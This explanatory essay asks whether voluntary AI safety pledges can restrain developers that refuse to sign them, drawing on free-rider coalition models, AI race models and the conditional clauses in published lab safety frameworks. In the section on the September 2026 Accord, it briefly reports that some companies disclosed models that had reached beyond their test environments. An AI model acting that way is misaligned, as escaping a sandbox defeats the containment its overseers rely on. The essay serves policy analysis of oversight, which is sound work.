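# Can voluntary industry commitments restrain an AI developer that refuses to join them?

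## What the commitments are and who has stayed out

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that build artificial intelligence to test, secure, disclose or limit their models. No law requires the promised conduct, and a breach carries no legal penalty of its own. Governments have usually convened the signing, and the promises mostly concern frontier developers, meaning companies or laboratories that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Between July 2023 and November 2026, the best-known developers in North America and Europe each signed at least one of four such texts, but no single text has all their signatures. A promise binds only the party that makes it, so whether these commitments can restrain a developer that did not join is probably a harder question than whether signatories keep their word.

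A law, unlike a voluntary commitment, binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A contract needs consent, as a voluntary commitment does, but the other party can take a breach to court. A safety framework is a developer's own published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The company writes these rules and can change them without anyone else's agreement. The categories can overlap. A company that misleads customers about its safety practices may break consumer law, though the offence is the deception, not the broken pledge. Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the statute behind it binds them either way. Of the four instruments, only a law can impose a duty without consent on a refuser, meaning a developer that could join a commitment but declines.

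### The four texts

| Commitment | What companies promised | Signatories | Notable absentees | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, 21 July 2023 | Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), information sharing, protection of unreleased models, public reports on new models | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more in September 2023, including Nvidia and Cohere; Apple in 2024 | xAI; Chinese developers | None |
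| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; do not build or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below them | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI | DeepSeek, Alibaba | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI; President Trump | Microsoft, Amazon | None |
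| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, build shutdown mechanisms, share warnings of serious incidents | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia and, on some lists, Sakana AI; several governments | Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI; the US and Chinese governments | None |

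The 2023 commitments exist in two versions with different scopes. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the July version covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. A company still catching up to the frontier could therefore release a model without having to carry out the promised tests and reports. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, closes that gap by setting the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model. The companies intended the promises to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

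The seven original signatories did not settle when a developer should release open weights. These are the parameters a model learns in training, posted for anyone to download and modify, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. Ee and O'Brien found the lack of consensus unsurprising, since Meta had released some of its most advanced models this way and most of the other companies were more reticent. They also noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release. This is a general problem with trying to win over a refuser by negotiation, because the easiest way to get a reluctant company to sign is to leave out whatever it objects to.

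The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments brokered, went furthest on paper. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. None of the other three texts has a condition under which a signatory must refrain from building something. The companies chose their own thresholds, however, which gives them a lot of discretion. Zhipu AI of Beijing signed at the outset, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later.

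The Accord of September 2026 takes its name from an executive order issued the same day, in which President Donald Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Webindia123's wire report, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives the same document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the Accord's chief architect. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026), the idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before a White House lunch, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia helped gather support among the guests.

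Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
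- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of them.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they uncover.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked the accord's language on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

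All of this concerns how a company supervises itself. The four layers set no level of risk at which work must stop and include no commitments about other firms. Nvidia signed, and most frontier developers need its chips, but the layers don't address whom it sells them to. The Next Web found no penalties and no timeline. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, with a committee of about ten people. They added that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised them before.

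The experts they spoke to disagreed about its value. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society went further, arguing that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection matters most for a developer that refuses to join, because each of these remedies could affect a company that had signed nothing.

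The Paris Call is longer and also places obligations on governments. In the version that the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to having mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use, but the clause leaves open when to use them. It also cannot cover open weights that other people are already running. For those, the developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards but promise nothing specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the text sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too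 weak.

The number of Paris signatories depends on the date of the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signers as of 9 November, with a note that the text remains open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch list had nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with Sakana AI absent. The wording also varies slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian text does not.

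Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four texts, so refusal is not limited to one or two companies. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. Meta, which has rejected a coordinated slowdown, supplied the Accord's first draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed the Accord, but neither company signed it. Six weeks later, in Paris, Microsoft accepted shutdown mechanisms and, with qualifications, outside evaluation. Refusing a text is therefore poor evidence of recklessness on its own, because the company may have accepted a more demanding one elsewhere.

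### Four kinds of outsider

The word "rogue" covers at least four sorts of developer, and a pledge bears on each of them differently.

An open refuser publicly declines to join, as Amazon did at the White House lunch. It owes nothing under the Accord, so nobody can accuse it of breaking the Accord's terms. A pledge can affect such a company only through other people: customers or employees who prefer signatories, suppliers who decide not to sell to it, judges who look at what careful firms in the industry do, and legislators who turn the promised steps into legal duties. Each of these routes works only if someone other than the signatories acts, or if the signatories do something they have not promised in any of the four texts.

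A signatory that does not comply is an easier case, at least in principle, because a pledge directly addresses only those who sign it. Outsiders can hold the signatory to what it promised, and the audits and incident reports in the 2026 texts could help them notice a breach. However, signatories' record of keeping their promises is mixed.

A developer in another jurisdiction may never have been asked to join. The Accord was an agreement between an American president and the heads of American companies, so DeepSeek's absence from it is not evidence of DeepSeek's attitude to audits. Foreign developers can sign when the invitation is international, as Zhipu AI did in Seoul. But distance weakens the pressure behind a signature, because a developer abroad may sell to different customers and answer to different courts.

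An ordinary pledge cannot reach a developer that hides its work, because others can hold a company to a promise only if they know of the project and can observe some of what the company does. The 2023 commitments on red-teaming and reporting applied to public releases, so they would not have covered a model kept for internal use, even at a signatory. The Paris Call comes closer to reaching hidden work. It mentions internal use, and the governments that signed it promised secure and confidential channels through which employees and others could raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Because governments made this promise, it could in principle protect someone who works for a company that never signed, provided the company is within those governments' territory.

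These positions can overlap, since a signatory may conceal a project and a foreign developer may refuse openly. But they call for different remedies, because the main difficulty with a hidden developer is detection and the main difficulty with a foreign one is jurisdiction. A domestic developer that refuses openly presents neither difficulty. Its identity is known and a legislature could bind it, so it is the clearest test of what promises can achieve without a law.

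### What "restrain" could mean

Anyone who says that a commitment restrains a developer that refuses to join it is making at least one of four claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Deterrence means the developer never begins a project it would otherwise have begun. This effect is the hardest to observe because companies seldom announce the models they decided not to build.

The obvious way to delay an AI project is to restrict the developer's access to compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. Frontier training needs so much compute that a developer who loses access to chips or rented data centres may have to wait, even if its intentions have not changed.

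Stopping means that the developer abandons work already under way or withdraws a model. It is the most demanding outcome. For open weights, it must happen before publication, because withdrawing a model later does not remove the copies already downloaded.

The last outcome is that the developer goes ahead more safely, with better tests, tighter security or an outside audit it would not otherwise have commissioned. Most of the commitments in the four texts are of this kind, which limits what recruiting more signatories could achieve. If Amazon signed the Accord and honoured every line, it would owe its customers and the public a set of controls and audits, but it would not be obliged to pause.

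All four outcomes have to be judged against what the developer would have done anyway, and it is easy to give a pledge too much credit. According to Rugaber and colleagues, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026. Its president signed the Accord the next day. If he had signed before the halt, the halt would have looked like the Accord's first success.

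## Why a developer may gain by refusing

A developer that stays out of a safety pledge may still get most of its benefits. If its rivals test their models more carefully and release them later, the refuser faces weaker competition and a lower risk of an industry-wide disaster, without doing the extra testing or delaying its own releases. Economists call such a party a free rider, and they studied the problem in cartels and environmental treaties before anyone applied it to AI. Their central result is that, among similar parties, a stable pact can be much smaller than the one that would serve them all best.

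In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues studied a cartel whose members cut output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without cutting output, so each earns more than a member does. The economist George Stigler had made the same point about mergers in 1950, writing that the promoter of a merger can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A cartel can survive this if it is a stable coalition, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied the problem for treaties, which no third party can enforce. Voluntary AI commitments face much the same problem.

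### The stable coalition, step by step

*Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003) gives the simplest version, in which each country either pollutes or abates. Applied to AI, the model has N identical developers, each of which either restrains itself or does not. A developer that restrains itself loses c, and every developer, itself included, gains b. No developer restrains itself alone, because b is less than c, but all of them would be better off if all did, because c is less than Nb. Members of a coalition decide jointly whether to restrain themselves, and each outsider decides separately.

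1. An outsider never restrains itself, since it would pay c for a benefit of only b.
2. A coalition of k members restrains itself only if kb is at least c. Each member then nets kb − c. A smaller coalition does nothing.
3. Take the smallest k that meets this condition. If one member leaves, the remaining k − 1 no longer find restraint worthwhile and give it up. The leaver loses whatever the pact brought it, so it has no reason to go.
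4. An outsider that joins this coalition pays c and adds only b to its own benefit, so it stays out.
5. In any larger coalition, a member can leave without bringing the pact down. It saves c, loses b and comes out ahead.

Only one size of working coalition is therefore stable: the smallest k for which kb is at least c.

Suppose there are six developers, with c = 5 and b = 2. Two members would each net 4 − 5 = −1, so a pair does nothing. Three members would each net 6 − 5 = 1, while the three outsiders would each gain 6. A fourth developer would net 3 by joining, but it gets 6 by staying out. If all six joined, each would net 12 − 5 = 7, more than the outsiders gain when only three join. But any one of the six could then get 10 by leaving.

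Keeping the cost at 5 and changing the benefit shows how the size of the pact relates to what it achieves.

| Benefit b | Stable size | Net gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total if all six joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 38 | 114 |

The coalition is largest when there is least to gain from it. If restraint is barely worthwhile, a pact benefits its members only if at least five of the six developers join, and those five achieve most of the small possible gain. If restraint is very valuable, two developers benefit from a pact on their own, so the other four stay out and the group forgoes two thirds of the possible gain. Kolstad calls this result "well-known, though depressing". Barrett similarly found, using two other models, that agreements achieve little more than no cooperation would when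 many countries share the resource. In an example by d'Aspremont and colleagues, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms.

Uncertainty about the benefit b tends to shrink the stable coalition. If b is equally likely to be 1.2 or 4, and developers learn which before they sign, the stable coalition has five members in the first case and two in the second, or 3.5 on average. If they never learn and act on the average benefit of 2.6, it has two. Kolstad proves that this kind of uncertainty generally makes the coalition smaller, apart from rounding, although learning the true value after signing can make it larger or smaller.

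Larger coalitions are possible under extra assumptions. One proposal that Kolstad discusses is to void the whole agreement if anyone leaves. In the example with b = 2, a developer that left the pact of six would then lose its 7, so nobody would leave. But the other five would still net 5 each by carrying on without it, so they might not give that up to punish one defector. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) instead assume that signatories cooperate only partly, and find that the coalition can then be large and grow over time. Similarly modest demands may partly explain why AI pledges have long lists of signatories.

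### When one accident harms everyone

In the model so far, each act of restraint adds the same benefit. A catastrophe works differently, because one accident anywhere could ruin every developer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six developers has a 5% chance of causing such an accident if unrestrained and a 1% chance if restrained, and that the accidents are independent. The total risk is one minus the probability that all six avoid an accident.

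- If none restrain themselves, the total is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%.
- If five do and one refuses, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or 9.7%.
- If all six do, it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%.

On these numbers, five developers achieve about four fifths of the reduction in risk that six could, so a safety pledge has value even before everyone has joined. But the one developer that refuses is as dangerous as the five signatories together, whose combined risk is 4.9%.

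The independence assumption may overstate how much the five signatories reduce risk. Developers use similar methods, so several of their models could share a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, any circumstances that caused an accident at one unrestrained developer would cause one at all of them, and restrained developers would be vulnerable only in a subset of those circumstances. Total risk would then be 5% whether one developer refused or all six did, so restraint by five would not reduce it. It would fall to 1% only when the last refuser joined. The calculation also holds each developer's risk fixed whatever its rivals do. A refuser's risk could rise if it won customers from slower rivals and built bigger models as a result, or fall if it learned from their published safety research.

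A shared accident also changes the refuser's incentives, because it would be among the victims. In the independent case, joining five restrained developers cuts its chance of ruin by 3.8 percentage points. Restraining itself when nobody else does cuts that chance by only 3.1 points, because its rivals are more likely to ruin it anyway. Suppose restraint means giving up benefits worth between 3.1% and 3.8% of what a developer would lose in an accident. Each developer then does better to restrain itself if all the others do, but not if none of them do, so universal restraint and universal refusal are both stable.

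Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a much richer model. Two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm outruns safety, both face a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. What matters is the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous an all-out race would be:

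- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not.

In the worked example, the hazard is 0.9, which lies between the two cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better if they both slowed down, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. In this middle range, a pledge without penalties could conceivably help by convincing each firm that the other will slow down. At low risk it could not, because each firm would rather race whatever the other promised. A developer that thinks the danger is small is therefore hard to persuade, and may be entirely sincere.

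### Racing for a prize

Competition gives a developer a further reason to refuse if the first to reach some level of capability wins a large prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the best-known model of this, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it. In the 2016 model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. The model also measures enmity between teams, e. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

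Suppose the developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by setting its safety just below s − d. Winning this way is worth about s − d to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader therefore keeps its place only if s is at most d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

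More teams make this worse because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the leader and the runner-up is 1/(n + 1) for n teams. With full enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 86% with six. If a pledge requires more safety than d/e from the leader, the leader loses the race unless the runner-up also signs, and a close runner-up has the strongest motive to refuse.

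Some experimental evidence suggests that position in the race matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The researchers attributed unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to appetite for risk alone. The result is only suggestive for companies, which have boards, lawyers and investors.

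Models differ on whether openness would help. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They found that more knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is will cut safety accordingly. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In their model, a firm that secretly breaks the pace builds a larger lead the longer it can keep its new model internal, and at intermediate levels of risk, pacing may survive only if that period is short. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so information can only sharpen their competition, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. Frontier developers compete over many releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption looks closer to their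 situation.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare private and shared incentives in a model of three labs. The labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers while AI increasingly automates AI research. A lab that slows down gives up some of its chance of winning the market, and it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if that cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.25 points. Competition for the market accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

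In Gan's baseline, three labs race and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to the first lab's level would lower the risk to 6%. One lab acting alone thus achieves 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve, a little less than its one-third share of the industry. The rivals would speed up instead if the prize were smaller and the first lab slowed only slightly.

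Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. But if the accord led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would speed up in response. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts, because Gan assumes the 75% and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the chosen speed. If the assumed risk is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21.

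*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. A developer in that position might prefer that nobody race but still refuse to stop alone.

### Refusal without selfishness

All these models assume that a developer refuses because refusing benefits it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how well-meaning actors can also cause harm by mistake. Suppose several actors can each take some action that would affect everyone, such as releasing a powerful model, and each judges for itself whether the action would do good. If the action is in fact harmful, one overly optimistic actor is enough to cause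 the harm. When each of n actors has an independent probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With six developers and p = 10%, that chance is 47%.

The proposed remedy is for an actor in this position to consider the others' judgement as well as its own. If the six developers acted only when at least four of them approved, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 0.13%. The vote would protect real developers less than this, because they read the same research and hire from the same places, so their errors are probably not independent. Commercial interest also influences their judgements. More importantly, a majority rule restrains only a developer that agrees to be outvoted, and the most confident developer is the least likely to see a reason to agree.

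The unilateralist's curse is a reason to take a refuser's arguments seriously without accepting its decision. A lone dissenter is sometimes right that the group is too cautious. But if one developer goes ahead where five equally informed rivals have held back, their caution is evidence that it has misjudged the risk.

### What sanctions change

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which players may commit to safety but are free not to. Two players compete over many rounds for a large prize. Safe work costs more and takes longer, while unsafe work risks a disaster that wipes out the unsafe player's own gains. Successful strategies spread through a population by imitation. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, it is better for both the player and the group when the risk of disaster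 is below 33%, and safe work is better for both when the risk is above 78%. Between those thresholds, the group would do better with safe work, but players drift towards unsafe work.

Punishing all unsafe work helps in the dilemma zone, but when the risk is low it can suppress innovation that would have benefited everyone. Han and colleagues therefore model players who can first commit to safety, and only those who break that commitment are punished. Either the other player or an outside institution imposes the penalty, which slows the violator down. Where punishment is weak, some players promise safety and cheat. The researchers conclude that a voluntary approach needs enforcement to be effective, but none of the four AI texts carries a penalty.

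A player that never commits and always works unsafely escapes punishment. At low risk, it takes over the population. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, it loses to players who offer to commit, work safely with anyone who accepts, punish cheats, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses. It loses because it never gets a slow, careful rival to exploit. At higher risk, players who work safely without committing come to dominate.

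This is the most encouraging result for the hope that promises alone can discipline a refuser, but the model assumes that a disaster ruins only the player that took the risk, which fits catastrophic risk poorly. Under that assumption, signatories that answer a refuser with unsafe work endanger only themselves. In the six-developer example above, the same retaliation by all five signatories would raise the total risk from 9.7% to 26.5%. The result is more plausible for harms that fall mainly on the company responsible, such as a faulty product that drives its customers away.

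### When the alternative is a worse rule

A voluntary agreement can succeed despite free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, consider a regulator that sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens to tax every firm if the industry misses it. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units, and the regulator wants a total of 16. If both firms join, each cuts 2 units. If only one joins, it has to cut all 4 units. If neither joins, both pay the tax. The table gives firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

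| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If one firm joins, the other prefers to stay out and earn 100. The firm that joined prefers to remain, because leaving would bring the tax and cut its profit from 84 to 64. The industry meets the target, with one firm making all the cuts. Dawson and Segerson show that with more firms, an agreement of this kind always has a stable form, in which just enough firms join to make joining worthwhile. The arrangement is unfair, and it is wasteful because spreading the cuts evenly would cost less. The agreement can also fail. With a target of 12 units, a lone participant would earn 36, no more than under the tax, so an outcome in which nobody joins is also stable.

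The threat works because members now face a penalty if the coalition collapses, so they will accept a heavier burden to avoid it. In the earlier derivation, members that gave up only returned to zero. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, add that even a voluntary agreement needs enforcement, which somebody has to pay for.

The result applies to AI only if the members can make up for what the refuser does. Developers cannot offset one another's accident risk as easily as one factory can offset another's emissions by cutting its own further. Suppose a regulator set the target for total accident risk at 5.9%, the level when all six developers are restrained. With one refuser at 5%, the other five would each have to cut their own risk from 1% to about 0.18%. If the target were 4%, they could not meet it even by closing down.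 The result applies better to shared tasks, such as paying for safety research or building common tests, where a few companies can do the work for everyone.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The small number of frontier developers fits the coalition models fairly well, because one company's departure could noticeably change the risk or competition that the others face, and that effect keeps a small coalition together. The models' assumption that developers are identical is a poor fit. A leader with a comfortable margin can be more cautious than a company struggling to catch up, and a developer with a valuable existing business has more to lose from a disaster than a start-up. These differences may help, since Kolstad cites later work by Barrett in which differences between countries reduce free riding and support larger coalitions.

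Signatories of the existing pledges also probably gain at least as much as they give up. Far more companies signed the Seoul commitments than a model of burdensome restraint would predict. Signing may have required little of them, which is a simpler explanation than that they overcame free riding. The same was probably true of the Accord, since the companies were already taking some of its steps. When a company gains more goodwill from a promise than it gives up by making it, it has no reason to free-ride, and a long list of signatories is little evidence that the same companies would accept a limit on how fast they develop AI. Goodwill also goes mainly to those who sign, whereas a refuser shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe.

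Finally, everyone in these models agrees on the size of the danger. Real developers disagree about it, and an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell a free rider from a company that considers the promised measures useless or the risk exaggerated. The distinction matters because a free rider may join if staying out becomes less advantageous, whereas a developer that doubts the danger may also respond to evidence.

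## How one refusal weakens the promises of those who joined

A developer that stays out of a pledge can also change how the signatories behave. Suppose it releases a powerful model without the safeguards they have promised. Some customers prefer a product with fewer restrictions, so a signatory loses revenue that it needs for its next model. The signatory's own safety framework may then allow it to lower its safeguards, since a rival has gone ahead without them. This would break no promise, because its commitment was conditional and held only while rivals accepted comparable limits.

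The sequence can stop at any point. The outsider's model may be too weak to attract anyone, customers may prefer a careful supplier, or the signatory may accept the loss. At least three leading developers can take the last step under their published frameworks. It is harder to establish whether a refuser has ever pushed one of them into taking it.

### What the frameworks allow

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted this passage when the company dropped it. The first version already had an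 exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, added a wider exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

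Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations unilaterally. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' conduct affects its obligations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
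- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

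A single developer's refusal can release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay. If a close competitor cannot show that its model is safe, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor a field of careful rivals. The company may still choose to pause, and it made this explicit in version 3.1 (April 2026). Its change log records no change to the three conditions in versions 3.2 (April) and 3.3 (May) (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also said in 2026 that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, but that condition would not be met if a prominent developer refused.

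OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses of their own, which differ in how much they permit.

| Framework | What rivals' conduct changes | Limits on relaxing | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 (February 2026) | No duty to delay if a close competitor lacks strong safeguards | If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must publish its analysis and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2.0 (October 2024): might lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them |
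| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | May adjust safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable ones | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival | First version (December 2023): no such exception |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2 (February 2025) | Adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other relevant organisations adopt similar ones | None attached to the clause | First version (May 2024): presented as exploratory |

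The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's clause is the most specific of the three, since it applies only after a confirmed release by a rival and sets a floor. Google DeepMind's is the loosest, because other companies' failure to adopt similar rules could alone be enough to trigger it.

Some people had understood Anthropic's earlier promise as unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones, but conceded that it had been easy to get another impression. A critic replying to the post on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. When outsiders mistake a conditional promise for an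 absolute one, a law can seem less urgent than it is.

### When a rival's conduct is a reason to relax

Anthropic argues for conditional promises on the grounds that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

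A second argument is that a strict rule can put pressure on the people who apply it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (cited in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Passing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so Anthropic had a strong motive to find that its models had not passed it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Still, a rule with such severe consequences may make a company's tests less trustworthy.

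Making a commitment conditional can also help start cooperation. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's race model, each firm will slow down if it expects the other to, and a firm can create that expectation by credibly promising to match its rival's restraint. The usual objection is that firms that make this promise would also match a rival's lack of restraint, so the least careful developer would set the level of care for everyone.

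How much one refusal weakens other companies' promises depends on the kind of harm those promises are meant to prevent. If a developer that refused to join publishes a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, an attacker turned away by a careful company can use that model instead, so the company's safeguards against this misuse prevent less harm. Accidents are different, because each unsafe system adds its own danger, and a company's safeguards against causing one are just as useful when a rival has none.

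In the earlier example of six developers, a single refuser left the total risk of catastrophe at 9.7%. If one of the other five relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises from 1% to 4%, it is still safer than the refuser, at 5%, but the total rises to 12.4%. If all five do the same, the total is 22.5%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the worst rival is therefore weak protection by itself. Its other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, would matter more here. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and five companies could each judge their own contribution small.

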